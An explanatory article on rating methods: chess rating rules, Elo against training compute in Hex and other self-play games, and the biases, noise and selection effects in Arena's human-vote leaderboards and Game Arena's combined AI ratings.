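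Chess federations have special rules for very unequal games. The rating regulations that FIDE (2023) approved include a 400-point rule, which counts any rating difference above 400 points as 400. Sonas explains in an article by Friedel (2025), *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, that the rule limits expected scores to between 8 and 92 per cent. In 199 games between players rated 2600 to 2799 and opponents rated below 2000, the stronger side scored 96.5 per cent.

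The cap therefore lets strong players gain points just by playing much weaker ones. An established adult player rated below 2400 drops 1.6 points after losing to a much stronger player, and at the actual scoring rate would lose about 0.9 points per game on average. These gains and losses don't reflect a change in either player's strength.

In October 2025, FIDE removed the cap for the roughly 70 players rated 2650 or above. This created the opposite problem, because FIDE's table rounds the favourite's expected score to 100 per cent once the rating gap exceeds 735 points. In Sonas's example, a grandmaster who scores a typical 12½ out of 13 against such opposition gains 5 points with the cap but loses 5 without it. For rapid and blitz chess, FIDE (2024) left out games with a gap of 600 points or more if either player is rated above 2600.

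Minimum ratings hide differences among the weakest players. FIDE lists anyone who falls below 1400 as unrated, so a player who would be at 1390 looks the same as one who would be at 600. It also disregards a newcomer's first event if they score zero. To calculate a first rating, FIDE adds two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800, which work like a prior. Someone who wins one game and loses four against opponents rated 1500 starts at 1428. If the win had been a draw, the result would be 1356, and FIDE would publish no rating.

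When FIDE compressed its rating list in March 2024, each player rated between 1000 and 2000 gained 40 per cent of the distance to 2000, according to *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300,000 players*. A player at 1000 moved to 1400 and one at 1200 moved to 1520, so the stronger player's expected score against the weaker fell from 0.76 to 0.67 without either playing a game.

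## Rating against training compute in the game of Hex

Hex on a small board lets researchers measure the whole distance from random play to perfect play, which nobody can do in chess. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped grid of hexagons, each trying to connect their two sides of the board. A game can't end in a draw, and whoever moves first wins with perfect play. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used MoHex to follow ratings across this whole range as training compute increased.

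### The experiment

Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns a game by playing against itself, using a tree search to look ahead from each position. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the networks from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved snapshots of the models at intervals during training, which gave 2,800 to rate.

Every pair of snapshots for the same board size played 1,024 games, half with each colour, for a total of about 700 million games. Because the networks were small, training took only about 500 hours on graphics processors, and the rating games took another 100.

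The best snapshots then played 128 games against MoHex and scored about half the points. Jones therefore set perfect play at zero, so weaker players have negative ratings. This anchor is approximate, because the match result has a standard error of roughly 30 Elo points.

### The fitted curve

A single training run starts at random play, improves and levels off, sometimes well below perfect play. For each board size, Jones took the highest rating that any run had reached at each level of compute, and fitted a curve to those best results. Let C be the training compute in FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) and b the number of cells along one side of the board. The curve has three parts:

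`line = 510 × log10(C) − 430 × b − 4400`

`floor = 570 − 270 × b`

`rating = the line, but never below the floor and never above 0`

As training compute C increases, the rating is flat at first, rises linearly with log10(C), and then flattens again, forming a double ReLU curve. On a 9×9 board, the first flat section is at −1860 and the rising section follows 510 × log10(C) − 8270.

| Training compute in FLOP | Value of the line | Rating | Expected score against perfect play |
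|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | −2150 | −1860 | 0.002% |
| 10^13 | −1640 | −1640 | 0.008% |
| 10^14 | −1130 | −1130 | 0.15% |
| 10^15 | −620 | −620 | 2.7% |
| 10^16 | −110 | −110 | 35% |
| 10^17 | 400 | 0 | 50% |

The fitted rating stays at its floor until training compute reaches about 3.7 × 10^12 FLOP, then rises to zero at about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP and stays there. The range over which it rises spans a factor of about 4,400 in compute. The sharp corners in the fitted line are a simplification, since the real results follow a smoother S-shape.

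At the floor of −1860, a random player would beat a perfect one only about once in 45,000 games, so a match of 1,024 games could not confirm that rating. The rating comes from adding up the rating gaps between snapshots of intermediate strength, so it depends on those gaps being additive.

Jones rounds the slope to 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and says that a player needs about twice its opponent's compute to win two games in three. The fitted slope is slightly steeper, since doubling the compute adds 154 points, which gives an expected score of 71 per cent.

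Each step up in board size lowers the line by 430 points, so reaching perfect play takes about 7 times as much compute (10^(430/510)). For Hex, at least, a curve fitted only to the smaller boards, which need less compute, also predicted the results on larger ones, and the error shrank quickly as more boards were included in the fit.

All these ratings are for networks that searched 64 positions per move. A larger search made the same network stronger, up to a point. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much search without changing the rating. A curve of rating against training compute therefore applies only to a particular amount of search.

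### Two inconsistent figures for the floor

Jones writes in the text of the paper that each step in board size adds 500 points to the distance from random to perfect play and quadruples the compute needed to improve on random play. But the paper's table of fitted parameters, the source of the formulas above, gives 270 points and a factor of about 2.1.

| Board | Floor | Compute at which improvement starts | Compute for perfect play |
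|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | −240 | 4.9 × 10^10 | 1.4 × 10^11 |
| 5×5 | −780 | 2.1 × 10^11 | 7.0 × 10^12 |
| 7×7 | −1320 | 8.7 × 10^11 | 3.4 × 10^14 |
| 9×9 | −1860 | 3.7 × 10^12 | 1.6 × 10^16 |

The figures in the text can't all be right. If the compute needed for perfect play grows sevenfold per step and the compute at which improvement starts grows fourfold, the ratio between the two, which sets the length of the curve's sloping part, grows by a factor of 7/4. At 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, that adds only 122 points, not 500. The parameters in the table don't conflict in this way, so they are more reliable.

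The table gives 540 points and a factor of 4.2 over *two* steps in board size, close to both figures in the text, so perhaps the text describes two steps by mistake. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law* (2025), a survey of research on how performance grows with scale, repeats the fourfold figure.

### Drawing random numbers

Jones noticed that the Hex results resemble a much simpler game, an idea credited to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the player with the highest number wins. If one player draws 20 numbers and the other draws 10, each of the 30 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins 20 times in 30. In general, a player with n draws beats a player with m draws with probability

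`n / (n + m)`

This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the number of draws as the player's strength. The rating gap between players with n and m draws is 400 × log10(n/m), so ten times as many draws are worth exactly 400 points. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang et al., 2026) proves that this holds when the numbers come from any continuous distribution, which rules out ties. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026) equivalently describes strength as the number of lottery tickets a player holds.

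In the toy model, each player gets a pool of strategies in proportion to its compute, and the player with the better strategy wins. Training may work a little like this. Jones found the resemblance intriguing but thought it could be a coincidence. The match is also only approximate, since ten times the compute gives odds of 10 to 1 in the toy model and about 19 to 1 on the fitted Hex line. More seriously, the toy model predicts a slope of 400 points per tenfold increase in compute for every game, whereas measured slopes range from about 150 to 510.

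The toy model has no ceiling, because a higher number is always possible, but we can add one. Suppose one draw in 1,000 is a perfect strategy, and two players who both hold one split their games. A player with 20 draws still scores 67 per cent against a player with 10. With 2,000 draws against 1,000, the score falls to 62 per cent, and with 20,000 against 10,000 it is practically 50 per cent. Doubling the compute then makes almost no difference, because both players have almost certainly found a perfect strategy.

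### Why the straight line is a power law

A rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of Bradley–Terry strength. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, point out what this implies for a rating that rises in a straight line with log compute. If the slope is c points per tenfold increase, then

`400 × log10(strength) = c × log10(C) + constant`

`strength = another constant × C^(c/400)`

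Strength is therefore a power of compute, with exponent c/400. The toy model has an exponent of 1, and Hex has one of about 1.3. The expected score against an opponent depends only on the ratio of the two players' compute:

`expected score = 1 / (1 + (C_opponent / C_player)^(c/400))`

The same Hex results can look like diminishing or increasing returns. Each further 510 points takes ten times as much compute as the last, yet doubling the compute multiplies a player's strength by 2.4. Both descriptions predict the same scores, but Fogelson and colleagues show why the choice matters when comparing cheap and expensive models. Against a fixed opponent, both models' win rates approach 100 per cent, so the difference between those rates disappears, but the ratio of the models' strengths can keep growing.

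They suggest that strength may have no upper limit in some games without draws. Strength does have a limit on a finite Hex board, because even a random player who moves first has a tiny chance of playing a winning line by luck.

Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero models on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game of lining up five stones on a board whose quarters rotate. The exponent was 0.55 for both games, less than half the Hex figure. For Oware, a game of capturing seeds from pits, they found an exponent of 0.37, though training problems make that estimate less reliable.

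The method even works for single-player games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) rated agents in two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They gave every agent the same set of levels, and in each comparison the agent with the higher score on a level counted as the winner.

| Game | Points per tenfold compute | Exponent | Expected score with twice the compute |
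|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 510 | 1.3 | 71% |
| Toy model | 400 | 1 | 67% |
| Starpilot | 241 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Craftax | 224 | 0.56 | 60% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 0.55 | 59% |
| Oware | 148 | 0.37 | 56% |

Nobody has explained why the slopes differ so much. Neumann and Gros mention the games themselves and the shape of the networks as possible causes, since they varied only network width while Jones also varied depth. Their models also chose moves with a little randomness to avoid repeating the same games, and this can narrow rating gaps. Draws can also narrow them, and are possible in Connect Four and Pentago but not in Hex. The exponents are best read as properties of a whole experiment, including how its players were rated, rather than of the game alone.

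### Where the line bends or breaks

In Connect Four, ratings rose in a straight line as networks grew, then levelled off within about 10 points of a perfect player. Pentago ratings levelled off in the same way near a benchmark player that used a database of perfect moves for the first half of the game. Neumann and Gros left the flat part out of their fits, so their exponents describe only the slope below the ceiling.

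In Oware, the scaling trend failed much earlier. Beyond a certain size, larger networks were weaker than smaller ones, and checkers later showed the same reversal. Perfect play can't be the cause, because Oware models trained with different settings reached higher ratings. Neumann and Gros at first suspected the way their software presented the board to the network, but in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) they proposed another explanation. Games of Oware and checkers start from one position, branch out, and then narrow again as pieces leave the board, so certain simple endings come up very often. The largest Oware network kept improving on late positions during training, but its predictions for early positions first improved and then got worse. Early positions matter more because a search can handle most endings without much help from the network.

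This explanation fits the Oware evidence well but is not settled. Removing late positions from the training data did not fix the problem, and the pattern was harder to see in checkers.

Chess ratings can also level off far from perfect play. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes an AlphaZero-style program trained for two and a half days on eight graphics processors. With 100,000 searches per move, the program reached 3,251 on a scale set by Stockfish 13. A larger network built from an earlier one regained the earlier network's strength but did not surpass it. This may be due to a short training run or a flaw in the method, and is unlikely to be due to the limit of perfect play.

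Zheng and colleagues fitted straight lines to runs of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP and extended them to larger runs. At 10^18, the predictions were 41 points too high in Starpilot and 45 too low in Craftax. At 10^19, they were about 80 points too high in both. The largest runs used a network size chosen by extrapolation, but at 10^18 the same procedure had lowered ratings by only 8 points in Starpilot and 25 in Craftax. When this procedure was used at both levels, the last tenfold increase in compute added 210 points in Starpilot and 123 in Craftax, while the lines predicted gains of 241 and 224. The Craftax agent scored only 54 per cent on the benchmark, so it had plenty of room to improve.

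Two games and one further step in compute are not enough to tell a lasting bend from noise. Ratings extrapolated much better than the agents' average game scores, which is a good reason to use them for forecasting. But reversals can occur even when the overall fit is good. At around 3 × 10^14 FLOP, a smaller Craftax network temporarily overtook a larger one, apparently because agents were giving up fighting as they learned to enter a dungeon.

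The toy model's 400 points per tenfold can also be used as a benchmark for AI agents that spend more compute while working on a problem, as distinct from training compute. Liu and colleagues gave four language-model agents up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) on each of 14 open-ended problems, and rated each agent by its best solution so far at each budget. Starting afresh many times and keeping the best result would gain 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. Several agents gained faster than that at smaller budgets, but all four were gaining more slowly by the largest budgets. On one packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens among three sessions beat a single long session by 264 points and ten short sessions by 355.

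Liu and colleagues also found that leading human contestants gained more rating from each doubling of time as programming contests went on. They take this as evidence that people keep learning from a problem in a way that current agents do not. But the comparison is probably biased in the humans' favor, because it includes only contestants who finished in the top 50, and people who improved late were more likely to finish there.

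## General ratings from human votes

The rules of Hex determine who wins a game, but when two chatbots answer the same question, a person has to decide which answer is better, and that judgment depends on what the person wants and can notice. Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, collects these judgments and uses them to rate chatbots. People often treat its main list as a general rating, one that measures capability across many tasks.

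### How Arena collects votes

On Arena, a visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two models that the site has picked, labelled only A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation, and then votes that A is better, that B is better, that they tie or that both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Each vote counts as one game, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns the games into ratings. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) fits Arena's data by counting a tie or a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model.

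Arena discards some votes before calculating ratings. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it drops votes from prompts that try to make a model reveal its identity, which are fewer than 4 per cent of the total, and removes extra copies of very common prompts, which cuts about another 10 per cent. Since September 2025, it has also dropped votes from users whose choices look arbitrary.

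The resulting number measures how often Arena's visitors, using their own prompts, prefer a model's answers. They choose to come to the site, mostly ask what interests them, and rarely have an answer key.

### The adjustment for style

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or more neatly formatted. Arena corrects for this by adding a term for style to the Bradley–Terry model. For a single feature, such as length, the model becomes

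`400 × log10(odds of A over B) = R_A − R_B + β × (style_A − style_B)`

The fit can estimate β and the ratings together because each model writes longer answers to some prompts than to others. Suppose A wins 60 per cent of its votes against B, which is a lead of 70 points, and A usually writes more. If the extra length accounts for 50 points of that lead in the average vote, the adjusted lead is 20 points.

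Arena has also tried controlling for emotional tone. Since May 2026, it has used similar terms to remove two biases in votes taken during ordinary chats, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies.

The adjustment covers only the features someone has thought to measure, and it can remove too much. A longer answer may be better because it mentions a risk that the shorter one missed, and the fit cannot fully separate that from padding. The effect of style also depends on the task. Arena stopped using the adjustment by default on its search leaderboard in August 2025, after noticing that style had a different effect there.

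### The top of the list in November 2026

The text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November draws on 9.24 million votes and covers 427 models.

| Rank | Model | Rating | Leader's expected score against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 | |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 | 51% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 | 53% |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 | 53% |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1502 | 54% |
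| 15 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 1493 | 55% |
| Further down | Granite 4.1 8B | 1305 | 78% |

Only 34 points separate the first model from the fifteenth. Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the list in February, is one point above Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November. By the formula given earlier, a one-point lead would need nearly 500,000 direct votes to be two standard errors above zero, so the two models are effectively tied.

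The list used to be more spread out. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, measured the gaps between the leader and the models ranked 10th, 20th and 50th, averaged over categories of prompt. Between July 2024 and September 2026 these gaps shrank by 53, 61 and 66 per cent. Part of the narrowing could come from the list getting longer, since the 10th of 400 models tends to be closer to the top than the 10th of 100. But the number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader also rose by a factor of 2.4.

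Raman and colleagues suggest that developers face diminishing returns and catch up fastest where they are furthest behind. That is plausible, and it would mean the models really have become more alike in quality. But the same pattern would appear if the models still differed and voters had become less able to tell them apart.

### How noisy votes limit a rating

Many prompts are too easy to separate good models. If someone asks for a birthday message, both answers will probably be fine. Other prompts produce answers that the voter can't judge. Someone who asks whether two medicines interact may not be able to tell which of two confident answers is right. In either case, the voter can call a tie, choose more or less at random, or go by tone.

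Suppose a share q of votes are coin flips and the better model wins all the others. A coin flip is worth half a point on average, just like a draw, so the limit is the same as in chess when a share q of games are drawn. The largest gap that the votes can show is

`400 × log10((2 − q) / q)`

At q = 0.4, the better model wins at most 80 per cent of the votes, so its lead cannot exceed 241 points however much it improves.

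Noise also shrinks rating gaps that are well below the limit. If a share q of votes are coin flips and the better model wins a share p of the rest, it wins (1 − q)p + q/2 of all votes.

| Lead with no coin flips | Lead at q = 0.2 | Lead at q = 0.4 | Lead at q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79 | 59 | 19 |
| 200 | 154 | 112 | 36 |
| 400 | 272 | 187 | 57 |
| 800 | 367 | 234 | 69 |
| No limit | 382 | 241 | 70 |

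The share q is unlikely to be the same for every pair. Almost anyone can tell a fluent answer from gibberish, but two leading models may differ only in details that few voters check. This variation lets a whole list span more than 241 points, because models in between link the top to the bottom, as in the five-player example from the section on ceilings. It should also compress rating gaps most among the leading models.

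Nobody has measured q directly on Arena, but several results give indirect evidence about it. In the log that Chen and colleagues used, 18.7 per cent of votes were ties and 17.0 per cent were "both are bad". If the combined share of 35.7 per cent held even for very unequal pairs, the half points from these votes would cap the rating gap at about 265 points, even if no voter guessed.

*RSI Arena* (2026) describes a small voting site that ran for four days, both online and at a conference on language models. Of its 1,685 ordinary votes, 23 per cent failed checks such as whether the voter had enough time to read both answers. Yet voters passed 100 of 102 tests in which one answer was off-topic. People seem to spot very bad answers reliably, so most of the noise in the votes probably comes from comparisons between two reasonable answers.

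Surge AI, which sells human evaluation of AI and so has an interest in finding fault with volunteers, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them. If its reviewers were right, the votes in that sample were about as accurate as guessing. Random voting could produce that figure, but so could a consistent preference for confident or heavily formatted answers. Random votes shrink the rating gaps between models, whereas a shared preference for style raises the ratings of models that write that way, even when their answers are worse.

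### Harder prompts and expert prompts

Arena mainly addresses this problem by rating models on harder prompts. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the first attempt, in which a language model scores prompts on criteria such as complexity, problem-solving and the need for specialist knowledge. The small model Llama 3 8B, which had ranked about level with an early GPT-4 on ordinary English prompts, fell well behind it on hard ones.

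Arena Expert, introduced in November 2025, is stricter. It keeps 5.5 per cent of prompts, compared with about a third for the earlier category. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* gives an example of the difference this makes:

| Model | All prompts | Expert prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |

A 5-point deficit on the general list became a 105-point lead on expert prompts, equivalent to going from 49 per cent of the votes to 65. This is good evidence that some voters could see a difference that did not show up in the general list. It is less clear that the difference is only in capability. Opus 4.5 gained 52 points on expert prompts when it reasoned before answering and 85 when it didn't, which is odd if expert prompts mainly reward solving hard problems.

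Hard tasks can produce wide gaps on other sites too. In *DSArena* (2026), people compare models' reports on data-science tasks. Claude Opus 5 won 324 of its 366 comparisons and has a rating of 1858, while GPT-5.6 Sol is second with 1725. Opus 5 lost only 11.5 per cent of its comparisons. Since it would lose about half of any votes cast at random, at most about 23 per cent of the votes can have been random, unless it won more than half of those by luck.

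Many questions about software are easy, so limiting prompts to that field isn't enough by itself to separate the top models. Arena's list for software and IT prompts has 3.09 million votes, and its leader is just one point ahead.

Narrower lists also have fewer votes, and a list with 5.5 per cent of the data has confidence intervals about four times as wide. On a subset of 52,096 votes in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), the first-placed model had 179 votes and a margin of 47 points either way, so its true rank could have been anything from 1st to 38th. More votes will narrow these intervals, but they won't help when the person who wrote the prompt can't recognise the better answer, which will happen more often as models overtake the people judging them.

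### Rising standards

Voters may also come to expect more of chatbots each year, and so judge the same answer more harshly in 2024 than in 2023. Chen and colleagues tested this on a public log of about 1.8 million Arena votes cast from April 2023 to August 2024.

They kept the 1,260,967 votes between models whose versions never changed, such as dated releases and models with published weights. They then measured how verdicts shifted from month to month within each of the remaining 2,231 pairs of models, so that the arrival of better models could not directly affect the result.

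| | Change per month, May 2023 to August 2024 | Change per month, 2024 only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes saying "both are bad" | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| Share of votes saying "tie" | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | +0.13 | 0.00 |

The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1 per cent, so a rise of nearly two points a month is large. Fourteen pairs of models had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024. The share rose in every pair, and from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall.

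The monthly rise was still 1.63 points after controlling for the language, subject and difficulty of prompts, and 1.30 points on easy English prompts, so harder questions don't fully explain it. Individual voters also became harsher, by 1.90 points a month among those seen over at least a month, so the rise didn't come only from fussier people joining the site. Newcomers were harsher from their first vote than earlier newcomers had been.

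The cause is harder to identify. Voters may have come to want better answers, or learned to spot more flaws in them. The average strength of models on the site rose almost steadily over time, so the effect of exposure to better AI can't be separated from the effect of anything else that grew over those months. The log also ends in August 2024, and voters' standards may have changed differently since then.

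Voters' preferences between two given models hardly changed in 2024, so the order of the models should hold across years, even though a share of satisfied users from 2023 cannot be compared with one from 2024. The order is less certain for the early months, because the stronger model's share of decisive votes fell by as much as 9.4 points during 2023, when there were few votes, before partly recovering.

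Even when the order of the models is stable, the gaps between their ratings can drift because of how the fit treats undecided votes. Suppose the stronger model always wins 66.5 per cent of the decisive votes, but these fall from 70 to 56 per cent of all votes as "both are bad" becomes more common. If an undecided vote counts as half a win for each model, the measured lead shrinks from 82 points to 65, even though neither the models nor people's preferences between them have changed. The votes that Arena began adding from ordinary chats in May 2026 are all decisive, which should widen the gaps. A 50-point lead may therefore mean something slightly different from one year to another.

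Chen and colleagues suggest correcting the absolute verdicts by keeping some unchanged models on the site as a reference. When they used other models' pairs to estimate each month's shift and subtracted it, the average rise for 18 frequently judged models fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

A rating can also mislead when a developer tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million Arena votes and 243 models and found that developers could do this with private versions. Meta had 27 versions on the site in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models also compete on the leaderboard.

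Picking the best of several noisy scores overstates the true score on average. If 27 identical models are rated with a standard error of 10 points each, the highest rating will be about 20 points above their true rating. Singh and colleagues showed this noise by submitting the same model twice, which received scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different candidate versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

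Arena replied that the first pair of scores had overlapping confidence intervals. They do overlap, and a difference of 17 points or more would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. But a developer exploits such chance differences by publishing the higher score.

The two sides disagreed more about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues used simulations to estimate it at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions are assumed to vary, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive. The standard-error formula gives a similar figure of about 14 points for 50 identical models with 3,000 votes each. Arena's figure is therefore the better estimate of the part of the gain due to luck. Even so, 11 points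 would lift the third-placed model above the second on the November 2026 list.

Fresh votes remove the luck from the chosen version's score, but if the versions really differ in how much voters like them, the chosen one keeps its advantage. Arena regards this as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. That is true only if the version voters prefer is also the most capable, and Llama 4 casts doubt on that. Meta's high-scoring entry was an experimental version that Arena described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The experimental version scored 6 points above Gemini 2.5 Flash in LMArena's example fit, which used votes released in July 2025 and did not adjust for style. On the November 2026 list, Gemini 2.5 Flash is 161st and Meta's public release of Llama 4 Maverick is 260th.

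Other complaints concerned data and removals:

- Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had received 20.4 and 19.2 per cent of the site's data, while 83 models with open weights shared 29.7 per cent. Arena answered that open models made up 40.9 per cent. The figures are closer than they look, because adding the 8.9 per cent for fully open-source models brings the paper's total to 38.6.
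- Training a model on Arena data raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge. The experiment shows that the data helps with Arena-like prompts, but not how much it would add to a rating from human votes.
- The site had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. The ratings of such models rest on old prompts and old opponents.

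Arena said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. It also said it publishes results only for publicly available models, which confirms that the scores of discarded versions stay private. It promised to mark retired models clearly. Since September 2025 it has labelled models tested before release "preliminary" until enough new votes come in.

### How few votes can change the order

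When the top models have close ratings, a few votes can decide which one ranks first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that deleting two Chatbot Arena votes, or 0.003 per cent of the total, replaced one version of GPT-4 with another at the top. In both deleted votes, the version that had been second lost to a much weaker model, once on a question about packaging Python code and once on a request for C++ project ideas.

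Upsets like these change ratings the most, because a rating moves further when the result is further from the expected score. Neither vote was necessarily a mistake, since the voter may have had a good reason to prefer the weaker model's answer.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues, whose count of three reversed votes appeared earlier, also tried deleting and adding votes:

| Data | Votes or games | Deletions to change first place | Reversals to change first place |
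|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena sample | 57,477 | 5 | 3 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |
| Basketball (NBA) | 109,892 | 24 | 15 |

Nine extra votes were enough to change the ranking in the Chatbot Arena sample, even when each went to the model that the ratings favoured. Rankings based on basketball results are nearly as fragile, so the problem isn't limited to chatbots or careless voters. Changing votes at random barely affected the overall order, so ordinary noise is much less of a threat than someone who knows which votes to target.

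The number of reversed votes needed to close a gap depends on the size of the gap and on how many votes the model has. For a model with 10,000 votes against opponents of about its own strength, reversing one vote moves its rating by about 0.07 points. Closing the 7-point gap at the top of the November list would take about 100 reversals, and closing the one-point gap on the software list would take about 14.

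Some other faults in the rating method affect the ranking less. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that a single rating per model mispredicts votes between closely related models, such as two sizes of the same model. Correcting for this changed Arena's ranking little, because most votes are between unrelated models.

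## General ratings from many games, and the limits of a single number

Ratings from games avoid the noise in human votes, but one game tests only a few abilities, so Game Arena also combines the results of ten games into one general rating. The November 2026 list that Plomecka and colleagues describe is based on 147,015 games played among 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

Players can see everything in five of the games: chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action, where each side tries to connect all its pieces into one group. In poker, Bargaining and Dark Hex (Hex with the opponent's stones hidden), each model lacks some information. The other two are team games for two copies of the same model. Word Association resembles the party game Codenames, and in the Coin Game, partners have to collect the right coins without talking to each other.

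Every game carries the same total weight in the Bradley–Terry fit. There are about three times as many Bargaining results as chess results, so a single chess result counts about three times as much as a single Bargaining result.

Each pair of models can play up to 40 matches of most games, 80 of Four in a Row and Bargaining, and 200 of poker, where a match is 100 hands. Playing every pair to the limit would have taken 384,200 matches and cost $3.8 million. To save money, the scheduling software regularly estimates the probability that one model in a pair is stronger than the other, and lowers the pair's limit as the result becomes clearer. The limit stays the same until that probability passes 95 per cent. It falls by about a fifth at 98 per cent and about half at 99 per cent, and reaches zero near certainty. This cut the cost to $1.4 million.

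Plomecka and colleagues tested the software on an earlier chess tournament of 6,120 games. It needed only 1,462 of them to put 98.9 per cent of pairs in the same order as the full tournament. The method is therefore good for ranking models, but its ratings, which also measure the gaps between models, were no closer to the full tournament's than if the same number of games had been spread evenly over all pairs.

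### Why the combined list is so narrow

The first and last models are 1,648 points apart in chess but only 346 points apart on the combined list, where ratings run from 424 to 78. The Elo formula predicts that the last model would score about one point in 13,000 games against the first at chess, and 12 points in 100 games on the combined list.

The table shows the spread in each game and how Gemini 4 Carbon, first on the combined list, compares with GPT-6 Luna, which is last. Neither model has played poker.

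| Game | Points between first and last | Carbon's lead over Luna | Carbon's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1,648 | 1,198 | 99.9% |
| Checkers | 1,375 | 742 | 98.6% |
| Lines of Action | 1,274 | 1,077 | 99.8% |
| Four in a Row | 995 | 874 | 99.3% |
| Dots and Boxes | 907 | −96 | 36.6% |
| Word Association | 706 | 614 | 97.2% |
| Dark Hex | 544 | 417 | 91.7% |
| Coin Game | 514 | 329 | 86.9% |
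| Poker | 439 | | |
| Bargaining | 317 | 175 | 73.3% |

Carbon's average lead across the nine games is 592 points. Its average expected score is 87 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of only 331 points, close to the 346 on the combined list. The combined ratings are fitted to scores rather than rating gaps, and a score cannot exceed 100 per cent, so Carbon's huge leads in chess and Lines of Action add little to its average score. Its modest lead in Bargaining and its deficit in Dots and Boxes lower that average considerably.

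A simpler example with two equally weighted games shows how strong this effect can be. In each row below, one model leads the other by an average of 400 points.

| Lead in the first game | Lead in the second game | Average score | Combined lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 91% | 400 |
| 800 | 0 | 75% | 186 |
| 1,000 | −200 | 62% | 84 |

The second row could describe a game of skill pooled with a game of luck, and the third describes two games that rank the models differently. Both cases compress the rating scale, and adding more games of either kind would not widen it. Among ten equally weighted games, one game of pure chance limits every combined lead to 512 points, and one game that a model always loses limits that model's lead to 382.

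Carbon comes close to the second case. It is first in six of its nine games and second in two, but last in Dots and Boxes. Without that game, its average expected score against Luna would correspond to a lead of about 459 points. Plomecka and colleagues don't explain the failure. Carbon used more than twice as many tokens per turn in Dots and Boxes as any other model, so it may have hit a limit on length or time, but that is a guess.

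Across all pairs of models, the average gap is 235 points within a game and 92 on the combined scale. The scheduling software probably contributes to the difference. It stops scheduling matches early when a pair is unevenly matched in a game, so most of that pair's results come from games in which the two are close. For example, Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 284 points in checkers, where they met 4 times, and trails it by 2 points in Dark Hex, where they met 40 times. Even after the adjustment that gives each game equal weight, their Dark Hex results count nearly eight times as much as their checkers results.

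The order of the models is much more robust than the gaps between them. Plomecka and colleagues tried six other ways of combining the games, such as averaging each model's rank, and at most 31 of the 741 pairs of models changed places. The top four also stayed the same when any one game was left out.

### Solved games, poker and bargaining

Checkers and Four in a Row are both solved, but the models' ratings in these games are among the most spread out, so most of these models must be far from perfect play. Even in Four in a Row, the leader is 87 points ahead of the second model, which implies that it would score 62 per cent against that model, whereas two perfect players would each score 50 per cent.

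In checkers, the upper half of the list spans 428 rating points and the lower half spans 947. In chess, the two halves span about the same number of points. Frequent draws may be compressing the ratings at the top of the checkers list, as they do among strong chess engines, but a group of unusually weak models at the bottom would also make the lower half span more points than the upper half.

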